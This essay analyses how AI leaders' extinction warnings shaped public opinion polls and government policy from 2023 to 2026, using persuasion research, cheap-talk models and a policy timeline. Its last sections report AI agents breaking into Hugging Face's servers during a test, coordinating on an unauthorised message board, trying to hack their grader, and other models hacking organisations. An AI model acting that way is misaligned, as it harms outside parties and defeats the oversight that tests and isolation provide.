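A social psychology textbook from Macmillan defines a credible source as one who seems both expert and trustworthy, and the AI warnings tended to combine these qualities. A 1951 experiment by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss showed the effect of expertise. People were more likely to agree that pharmacies should sell antihistamines without a prescription if they thought the article they read came from a medical journal rather than a popular magazine. An expert can still seem untrustworthy, and Lumen Learning gives the example of an expert witness paid by one side's lawyers.

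A speaker can seem trustworthy by appearing to make a sacrifice, but also by speaking without knowing that anyone is listening. In a 1962 experiment by Walster and Leon Festinger, participants overheard two graduate students talking and found the conversation more persuasive when they believed the students didn't know anyone was listening. The emails that OpenAI's founders exchanged in 2015 and 2017 are somewhat similar, because the founders were not writing for the public.

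| Speaker | Expertise on the danger | Apparent sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a frontier AI company | High on how AI works, less certain on catastrophe | Yes, unless the company gains in some other way |
| Outside advocate | Varies, high for Russell | Little |
| Climate scientist | High | Little |
| Republican politician who accepts climate science | Low | Yes, possibly a seat in Congress |
| Criminal who wants stricter courts | Some, from the wrong side | Yes |

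In the climate experiment, politicians who appeared to be sacrificing something by speaking persuaded people more than scientists did. Politicians know less about the atmosphere than scientists, but a listener could reasonably suppose that the scientists' evidence must be strong if it convinced someone with good reasons to resist it.

A warning that goes against the speaker's own interest is evidence of danger only if the speaker knows something about the danger. If a company head understood AI no better than the public and had a 5% chance of issuing a warning whether or not AI was dangerous, the likelihood ratio would be 1. The listener should then not change their estimate of the danger, even if the warning ruined the company and proved that its head was sincere. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei obviously knew a good deal about AI, but it is less obvious that they knew how likely a future system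 was to cause extinction.

The speaker's advantage may also fade. Hovland and Weiss noticed that people tend to remember a message after they have forgotten where it came from, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Over the years, people can come to believe a distrusted source's claim more and a trusted source's claim less. By 2026 many people who believed that AI might cause extinction may not have known whether they first heard the idea from Altman, Yudkowsky or a film.

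### When talk is cheap

A speaker who knows how the listener reasons can choose words accordingly, and economists have studied how much the listener can still learn from what the speaker says. They call a message "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by sending it. Such a message is informative only to the extent that the speaker and listener want the same thing.

In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an informed party can credibly tell a decision-maker when their interests differ. Their standard example fits AI quite well. In the AI version, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the maker knows it. An official wants the strictness of the rules to match the danger, while the maker wants them looser by 0.1. If the official simply accepted the maker's figure, the maker would report a lower one. The official would then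 correct for the understatement, and the maker would understate further, so no exact figure can be credible.

The maker can credibly convey only whether the danger is "high" (above 0.7) or "low" (below 0.7). An official who hears "high" knows only that the danger lies between 0.7 and 1, and so sets the strictness at the midpoint, 0.85. An official who hears "low" sets it at 0.35. At a danger of exactly 0.7, the maker would like a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so the maker has no reason to lie whether the danger is above or below 0.7.

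The reverse holds for an outside advocate who wants rules stricter by 0.1 than the official does. The line falls at 0.3, and the official should answer the advocate's "high" with a strictness of only 0.65, lower than for the same word from the maker. Once a speaker's wishes differ from the official's by 0.25 or more, in either direction, nothing the speaker says can inform the official.

The official needs to know whether the speaker wants stricter or looser rules than the official does. If a maker secretly wants stricter rules because they would hurt its competitors more than itself, the official should treat its report of "high" risk the same way as the advocate's. An official who mistakes that report for a reluctant admission will regulate too strictly, or at least in the wrong way.

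The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a decision-maker can nonetheless learn more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one. The figures in the first table illustrate why. Suppose an official will act on AI only if the chance of catastrophe seems higher than 25%. Listening to the advocate leaves the official's estimate at either 6% or 1%, so it can never change the decision, whereas the maker's warning can, because it raises the estimate to 34%. A busy official would be sensible to meet only the maker, even while thinking the advocate more honest. But an official who would act at anything above 2% is already preparing to act. For that official the advocate is the useful adviser, because only the advocate's silence, which lowers the estimate to about 1%, would justify stopping.

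Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi applied a related argument to political leaders in a 1998 paper called *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, but he visited communist China as president in 1972. Voters usually can't tell whether a politician proposes a policy because circumstances require it or because the politician always wanted it. When a famous anticommunist proposes friendlier relations with a communist country, voters find it hard to believe that he always wanted them, so they are more likely to think circumstances require them. A politician known for favouring such relations might know the same facts and fail to win support. Altman's request for licences had a similar advantage over the same request from a lifelong critic of technology companies, but that advantage disappears once people think of another reason why he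 might want them.

Speakers who need to prove that they mean it can send a costly signal, an act that informs because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. Michael Spence, an economist, set out the logic in 1973, using education as a signal to employers. For an AI company, the act must satisfy

cost to a sincere company < value of winning trust < cost to an insincere company

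An expensive act is evidence that a company believes its own warning only if the act is easier to bear for a company that believes in the danger than for one that doesn't. If delaying a model costs every company $10 million and trust is worth $20 million, sincere and insincere companies will both delay. A delay may be easier for a sincere company to bear because it also values the added safety.

By this standard the extinction statement was very weak evidence of sincerity, since an insincere company head could sign it almost as easily as a sincere one. Hinton's resignation from Google was stronger evidence, though he gave up less by leaving at 75 than he would have in mid-career. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.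 Companies can also signal sincerity by making sacrifices, most clearly by accepting a law that would bind them.

### The polls of September 2026

Coxon's resignation began a week of unusually prominent warnings. Amodei then published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Musk and Altman endorsed it. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore concluded in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders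 are saying".

A second poll two weeks later complicated that conclusion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, and only 3% trusted them a lot. The two majorities must overlap, so at least 47% of Americans both worried about survival and distrusted the people who had been warning them about it.

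Those people's views may be consistent. Someone who expects company heads to play down danger has more reason to take notice when they warn of it, while someone who expects them to say whatever is profitable has a reason to ignore them. Quinnipiac's question about trust does not separate these two expectations, or trusting leaders to tell the truth from trusting them to handle the technology well. Politico's question is more relevant, but it measures belief in the leaders' sincerity, and the mayoral experiment showed that listeners can think a speaker sincere but wrong.

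The distrust also predates the warnings of 2026. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, 82% of voters in a YouGov poll did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to a compilation by Public Citizen. Gallup (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but a little higher than in 2023 and 2024. The makers' warnings evidently didn't make the public like the makers, though people can act on a warning without liking the person who gave it.

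It is harder to say whether the warnings increased fear of AI. In October 2025, a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults found that a majority already expected disaster. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a much lower figure from a poll of 3,008 registered voters, completed on 3 June 2026 for the magazine The Argument.

| Poll | Date | What respondents said | Share |
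|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

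Much of the difference between the polls comes from their questions, because it is easier to be "somewhat concerned" about something than to call it likely. Some also comes from their samples, since registered voters differ from adults in general. Fear of extinction itself surely didn't halve over the winter and then more than double over the summer.

It is fairer to compare answers to the same question from the same pollster. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the warnings, the figure was 53%, so pessimism had grown before the warnings but not after them. However, the question was about daily life, so the results might not reflect a rise in fear of extinction.

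Even a clear rise would not have shown that the makers' warnings caused it, because none of these polls has a comparison group that missed the warnings. That month's news also covered AI agents misbehaving, including OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People could also have been drawing on their own use of AI. The causation may also be reversed, because someone who already fears AI will find it easier to believe that Amodei fears it too.

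Public fear may also have little political effect. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. The public did want restraint when pollsters asked about it directly. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Officials who read these results would see wide support for action but little risk of losing an election if they did nothing.

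### Testing the messenger directly

A researcher could test the messenger's effect fairly cheaply by showing the same warning to randomly chosen groups, with Altman's name on some copies, Yudkowsky's on others and no name on the rest. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes fairly close. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned texts: a summary of the dangers by Russell, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. Because the texts differed as well as the authors, any difference in the experts' reactions could come from the arguments as easily as from the names.

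*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) instead measured how far a single speaker moved an audience. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and objections from Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies went on largely unhindered, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people did not change their answer.

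Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience was not typical, since it had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Some attendees may also have felt they were expected to give a higher number, although they answered anonymously.

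Even so, the event points to a limit of the arithmetic above, which counts only the fact that someone gave a warning and leaves out their reasons. Soares had no AI company that his warning could hurt, and any listener could have predicted what the president of MIRI would say. On the illustrative figures, the warning alone should hardly have changed anyone's view. The newcomers may have changed theirs because they had an hour to hear the reasons, which an outside advocate can explain as well as a maker can. In the White House press room, by contrast, Yudkowsky's argument had been reduced to a single sentence, which somebody else read out.

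## How the 2023 warnings reached governments

On 4 May 2023, five weeks after people in the press room laughed at Yudkowsky's forecast, Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google spoke directly with Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House. Nine other senior officials attended, including the national security adviser and the commerce secretary. President Biden stopped by and told the four company heads that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to AP's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023).

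Nobody in the Biden administration mentioned extinction when describing the meeting with AI CEOs. The White House (2023) named risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, and Harris (2023), in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, listed much the same ones. Tech Newsday's *White House schedules meeting with top AI CEOs* reports that the invitation concerned the hazards of "current and near-term AI development", so this focus was planned from the start. Altman and Amodei may still have discussed more distant dangers at the meeting.

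### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

British officials used the word "existential" about AI before the extinction statement was published. On 24 May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three CEOs also agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government unit with an initial £100 million. The extinction statement, which all three had signed, was published six days later.

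On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* said that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the week before that AI might endanger humanity in the way pandemics or nuclear weapons do. It did not mention that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among them, though it described Sunak's meeting with all three and quoted Hassabis and Amodei welcoming the summit.

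Five days later, António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, briefed reporters in New York on hatred and lies on digital platforms, but he began with AI. According to *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he said the alarm bells over generative AI were deafening and were "loudest from the developers who designed it". He added that the developers had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that the world must take them seriously. He then warned that generative AI must not distract anyone from the damage digital technology was already doing.

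Guterres cited the people warning of the danger rather than their arguments, which is direct evidence that the messenger mattered. He did so again on 6 July in *Secretary-General's video message to the AI for Good Global Summit* (Guterres, 2023), when he said that "even tech leaders and experts" were warning about AI. "Even" makes sense only if listeners would expect tech leaders to say the opposite. But he then named autonomous weapons and disinformation as the dangers. The extinction statement mentions neither, and he had been calling for a ban on autonomous weapons for years, so he was using the makers' authority partly to support his own concerns.

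Britain convened the UN Security Council's first debate on AI on 18 July. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) told members that AI's "creators themselves have warned" of potentially catastrophic and existential risks, and that ignoring those risks would be a dereliction of duty to present and future generations. Three days later, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test their models before release, partly with outside experts.

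In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament in her annual address (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She attributed it to "leading AI developers, academics and experts" and added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected. She asked Parliament to adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, as soon as possible.

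By late October 2023, leaders were competing to be heard on AI. On 26 October, Sunak (2023) said at the Royal Society, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, that describing AI's opportunities would have been "the easy speech" to give. Four days later, Biden signed an executive order, which directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress. He required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and to share the results of their safety tests. His concerns included models that could escape human control through deception.

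Parts of that order resemble the safety tests and computing threshold that Altman had suggested to the Senate in May. However, Biden asked only for reports and did not require the licences Altman had proposed.

The summit opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration, as James and Suleiman (2023) reported for Reuters in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, they promised to cooperate on the dangers of the most advanced models. According to the UK government, they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if someone misuses a model or people fail to control it. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The text does not use the word "extinction", which may be one reason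 so many governments could accept it.

### What officials had written before 2023

Some critics think this sequence marks a complete break. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that policymakers used to mean "actual, proven risks" when they spoke of AI's dangers. He cites American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 as examples, and says that neither group mentions societal collapse as a risk of AI.

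The White House had acknowledged both the danger and the industry's warnings about it by 2016. In a report that year, the National Science and Technology Council described a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The Council also noted that "some influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to such fears, but it advised that they should have little effect on policy.

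The Council put human-level AI decades away, but cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of it by 2040. It called such predictions highly uncertain.

Kayser-Bril's argument is better supported in the case of the Commission. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* began with AI's economic and social benefits. According to the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021), the proposal graded AI systems from minimal to unacceptable risk, based on the threat each posed to people's safety or fundamental rights. Concerns about discrimination in hiring fit that scheme much more easily than concerns about the end of humanity.

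He does not discuss Britain, which fits his argument poorly. In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* stated that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. ("Non-aligned" means pursuing goals that its makers did not intend.) The government planned to work with defence officials, the security services and leading researchers on preventing catastrophic risks. This was government policy, although the passage comes near the end of the strategy and the plan was the last of ten actions in its chapter.

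On 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter made the news, the UK government published a white paper on AI regulation. The government gave existential risks from AGI as an example of "high impact but low probability" risks that a new central unit should monitor. It also wrote that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk.

| Date | Who | What they said about catastrophe | Whose warning they cited |
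|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | White House | Extinction is a conceivable outcome, but should hardly affect policy | Industry leaders, alongside science fiction |
| April 2021 | European Commission | No place for it in the scheme of risks | Nobody's |
| September 2021 | UK government | A long-term risk to take seriously | Nobody's |
| 29 March 2023 | UK government | High impact, low probability, to be monitored | Nobody's |
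| 4 May 2023 | White House | Nothing | Nobody's |
| 7 June 2023 | UK government | AI might endanger humanity, so countries should meet | Leading experts' |
| 18 July 2023 | Guterres | Existential risks may lie ahead, so the UN should act | AI's creators' |
| 13 September 2023 | von der Leyen | Reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | Developers', academics' and experts' |
| 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Advanced AI could do catastrophic harm | Nobody's |

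Governments had already heard that AI might cause human extinction, and two had acknowledged the risk in writing before 2023. In the summer of 2023, officials who had treated it as speculative or unlikely began to give it as a reason for holding a summit or creating an institution. They also began to cite other people's warnings as grounds for action, whereas the White House had noted industry leaders' fears in 2016 and set them aside.

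By early 2024, British ministers seem to have partly forgotten the 2021 announcement that the UK government was taking seriously the danger of AI slipping out of human control. The foreword to its *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* credits "thought leadership exercises" with revealing this danger, which it calls "autonomy risks".

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

An official who cites a warning may have acted because of it, or may have wanted a respectable reason for something already planned. Guterres reminded the Security Council that he had raised AI with the General Assembly six years earlier, so Altman probably did not prompt his interest in it. Governments' sudden attention to AI in 2023 and their attention to catastrophic risk also need different explanations.

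ChatGPT accounts for much of the general attention to AI in 2023. On the day of the White House meeting, The Sociable's *Tech CEOs called to White House to discuss AI risks* (2023) reported that ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing consumer application in history and had drawn the attention of American lawmakers. The Scottish technology site DIGIT also credited it with setting off the surge of interest in AI and intensifying the debate over regulation. Guterres told the Security Council that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months and that generative AI had "shocked and impressed" him. Governments would surely have held meetings about AI that year even without the company heads' warnings.

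If the products alone had made officials worry about catastrophe, officials who had seen them should have worried whether or not the makers had issued a warning. One way to test this is to look for times when governments had encountered only the products or only the warnings.

In a 2016 Wired interview quoted by MIRI, President Obama said that he and others had spoken to "folks like Elon Musk who are concerned about the superintelligent machine". He had nonetheless directed his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He heard fewer warnings than officials did in 2023, and those sent through official channels were milder. When the White House asked for comments that year, Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI responded without urgency, writing that "over the very long term" it would be important to build AI that shares its users' values, and that public money could help researchers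 start early.

At the White House meeting of 4 May 2023, officials talked about privacy, jobs and civil rights. ChatGPT had been out for five months and GPT-4 for seven weeks, but the company heads had not yet issued their joint warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Within six weeks of that warning, the British government and the UN had both cited it.

This pattern suggests that governments began to address catastrophe only when both the products and the makers' warnings were present. But it rests on a handful of observations from different governments, and the British white paper does not fit it, since it listed existential risk two months before the extinction statement. The US government had also heard many warnings by 4 May, including the pause letter and Hinton's interview three days earlier.

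The new products also prompted some of the warnings. Hinton had expected machines to need another 30 to 50 years or more to outdo people, and he changed his mind after seeing what the newest models could do. If GPT-4 alarmed both AI makers and officials, some officials would have become concerned without the warnings, and the record will make the warnings look more influential than they were.

### Scientists or company heads?

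Hinton and Bengio signed the same one-sentence warning as Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, so it is very hard to say whose signature influenced governments. A clean test would need two identically worded warnings, one signed only by scientists and the other only by company heads.

The pause letter approximates a warning from scientists. Bengio signed it but the three company heads did not, and the White House gave it a routine answer. The Downing Street meeting approximates a warning from companies. The published account names no independent scientist, yet it mentions existential threats. Both cases suggest that the company heads had more influence. But the pause letter also asked for a pause, which is much harder to grant than a conversation, and this could explain the cooler reply.

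Officials' descriptions of who was giving the warnings point the other way. Guterres's phrase "the developers who designed it" fitted Hinton, who had helped to invent the technology, at least as well as Altman, who ran a company. In his next sentence, Guterres called them "scientists and experts". The British government wrote only of experts, and von der Leyen named academics as well as developers. Among the officials who responded that summer, Jean-Pierre was unusual in attributing the statement to chief executives. Perhaps the others saw that politicians look better acting on the advice of scientists than on that of an industry.

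The officials' statements therefore support a narrower conclusion than critics of the companies tend to draw. They show that officials gave weight to people who had built AI, but not that officials would have given less to Hinton and Bengio if no company had joined in. Scientists also received official attention afterwards. Bengio and Russell testified to the Senate alongside Amodei on 25 July, and at Bletchley the governments asked Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI safety.

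### Advisers already in the building

People who feared AI catastrophe had been advising the British government for some time. If they, rather than the companies' warnings, caused governments' concern, officials should have voiced it before 2023, and the 2021 strategy fits that well. Officials should also have voiced it most where such advisers were active, which fits Britain's early lead.

One such adviser was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that works on extreme risks. Its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (the department in charge of AI policy) praised the March white paper for recognising that foundation models, large general-purpose models such as GPT-4, might need their own rules. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its new taskforce. Two months earlier he had published a Financial Times essay calling for a slowdown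 in the race to "God-like AI". In the United States, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had long funded research on AI risk, was also funding fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies.

The advisers' years of work had produced one paragraph on existential risk near the end of a strategy and a mention in a box of the white paper. Ten weeks after the white paper, existential risk was a reason for an international summit. The advisers had been there throughout, so their presence cannot by itself explain why the issue rose so quickly. CLTR listed "heightened concern around societal-scale risks from AI" among the major developments since March, which suggests that it also thought something outside the department had changed.

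In Kingdon's terms, these advisers were specialists with a proposal ready when the policy window opened. They were important because when Sunak suddenly took an interest in AI catastrophe, they could tell him what to do about it. Memos to Sunak from April and May 2023 would help to establish how important they were. If one of these memos contained a proposal for a safety summit before the company heads came to Downing Street, the companies' part in the decision would look considerably smaller. The advisers' role explains less about the statements of Guterres and von der Leyen, who spoke for different institutions and cited the makers more openly than Sunak's government did.

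### The race to lead

Sunak also wanted Britain to benefit. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that he planned to tell technology leaders on 12 June that the country should be the intellectual and "geographical home" of AI regulation. The UK government's *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI* (2023) warned that Britain must act quickly to remain one of the world's technology capitals.

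Parts of the safety summit announcement read like a pitch to investors. Officials said that Britain ranked third in AI behind the United States and China, that the industry employed 50,000 people there, and that leaving the EU allowed the country to move faster. In the same press release, they welcomed the data company Palantir's choice of Britain for its European AI headquarters. Von der Leyen had similar ambitions for Europe. She called the AI Act a blueprint for the whole world, said Europe should lead the way on a global framework, and offered start-ups time on European supercomputers.

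Rivalry between governments explains who held the summit, and why the host hurried to announce it, better than any warning does, but it doesn't explain the theme as well. A government that only wanted to lead could have held a summit on AI in medicine or education without upsetting anyone. Britain may have chosen catastrophic risk because no other government had claimed it. The EU already had a law in progress on safety and rights, and the United States had most of the leading companies. If Sunak's advisers reasoned that way, the extinction statement still helped them, because until that spring a prime minister who built a summit around the end of humanity would have risked being ridiculed as Yudkowsky was.

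Guterres had no country to promote. When asked on 12 June whether the UN should gather world leaders to discuss AI that September, he said it would not compete for summits and would support the one already announced. His statements are therefore better evidence of the warnings' influence than Sunak's or von der Leyen's.

### What company heads brought to the meetings

A large technology company can usually get a meeting with officials whether or not it has a warning to give. Nadella, who was not worried about AGI, attended the same White House meeting as Altman and Amodei. Sunak met Pichai two days after seeing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) focuses on growth and Britain's strengths in technology. Access alone evidently did not put extinction on the agenda, since some executives used their meetings to discuss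 other subjects.

The companies got an early hearing from governments. Harris met their heads in May, at a meeting the White House described as part of a wider effort that included advocates and civil rights groups. She met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders about AI ten weeks later, in July, as the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) records. When the Security Council held its debate that month, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the two outside experts who briefed it. He told members that governments could not leave the development of AI to private companies alone. At Bletchley, frontier AI companies joined academics and civil society groups in talks on the risks of the companies' own models.

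The companies' influence is easiest to trace in the proposal for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Altman and his colleagues had suggested on 22 May. Altman also attended a meeting of the UN's senior managers. On 12 June Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, because the IAEA was rich in knowledge and had "some regulatory functions". A reporter at the briefing called the idea OpenAI's. Guterres did not say where he had got it. He said that several groups had been discussing it and that only member states could create such a body.

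Guterres did not simply repeat the developers' warnings. At the same briefing, he found it interesting that people at the front line of AI development were "the first to say that regulation is needed", but added that it was unclear what some of them meant by it. Outside advocates had called for regulation well before the developers did, and the European Commission had proposed a law two years earlier, though Guterres may have meant only that the developers readily admitted the need for regulation.

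By July, Guterres had added the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to his list of models for an international AI body. The IPCC reviews research for governments but does not carry out inspections. OpenAI had proposed an inspectorate, but in September von der Leyen asked for a body like the IPCC, with scientists, independent experts and tech companies "all around the table".

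## Why attention led to few binding rules

Officials listened to the makers but mostly responded with promises that nobody can enforce. Governments have not created the international body that Altman and his colleagues proposed in May 2023, which could inspect AI laboratories. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, similar to the IPCC-style body that von der Leyen had asked for. Three and a half years after Altman asked the Senate to require licences, the US Congress has not passed a law on catastrophic risk from AI.

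An official can easily put a danger on the agenda. Sunak could announce a summit without asking Parliament, and the declaration that countries signed at Bletchley didn't oblige them to do anything specific. A law must also get through what Herweg and colleagues call the decision window, when opponents can block it. A law usually leaves some people worse off, and they will try to stop it.

### Promises and one law

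The seven companies that made commitments at the White House in July 2023 faced no penalty for breaking them. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further by promising to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and can change them afterwards.

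Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound companies because it relied on a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. But the order required only reports, so a company that reported an alarming test result had met its obligation.

The European Union went furthest. Under its AI Act, in force since August 2024, a general-purpose model counts as posing a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of Biden's threshold, unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must secure the model against intruders and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to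 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories to an accompanying code of practice must assess four risks, including loss of control. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, also places safety duties on developers of the largest models.

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so in 2023 anyone worried about large models could ask for an amendment instead of a new law, whereas Washington had no such bill to amend. That April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act responded to the pause letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention. Negotiators worked out the systemic-risk duties that autumn, over the objections of France, Germany and Italy, which wanted codes of conduct instead. The extinction statement deserves only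 part of the credit for those duties, since national governments had started discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out.

### The reversal of early 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had issued it without a vote in Congress, so Trump could revoke it the same way.

Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the third major summit, which the French called the AI Action Summit. The British had called theirs the AI Safety Summit. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. That week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the European Commission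 announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for AI harm.

The models had improved a good deal, and nobody had found that AI was less dangerous than the governments at Bletchley had supposed. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream had changed while the problem had not. Governments then dropped the measures they could end with a signature or a change of name, but the AI Act's duties for large models remained because repealing them would have required another long negotiation.

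### The warnings of September 2026

Amodei published a 38-page warning in January 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

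In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, and Meta described a similar case in early August, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

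Jacob Coxon was a little-known engineer until he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and his posts about leaving drew attention around the world. He later told New York's city council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

Four days after the resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", even trying to hack the system that graded them. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet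 and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to do this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because such agreements could break competition law. Within a week, chatbot subscribers had sued several of the companies on competition-law grounds. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

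Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Hassabis backed the general direction. This was a change from 2023, when none of the three company heads who signed the extinction statement asked for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense then because the models were too weak to learn from. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

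### What governments replied

On 14 September Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred a "partnership" with the companies and played down his own role. Other legislators wanted more than Amodei had asked for. *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, describes calls for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence.

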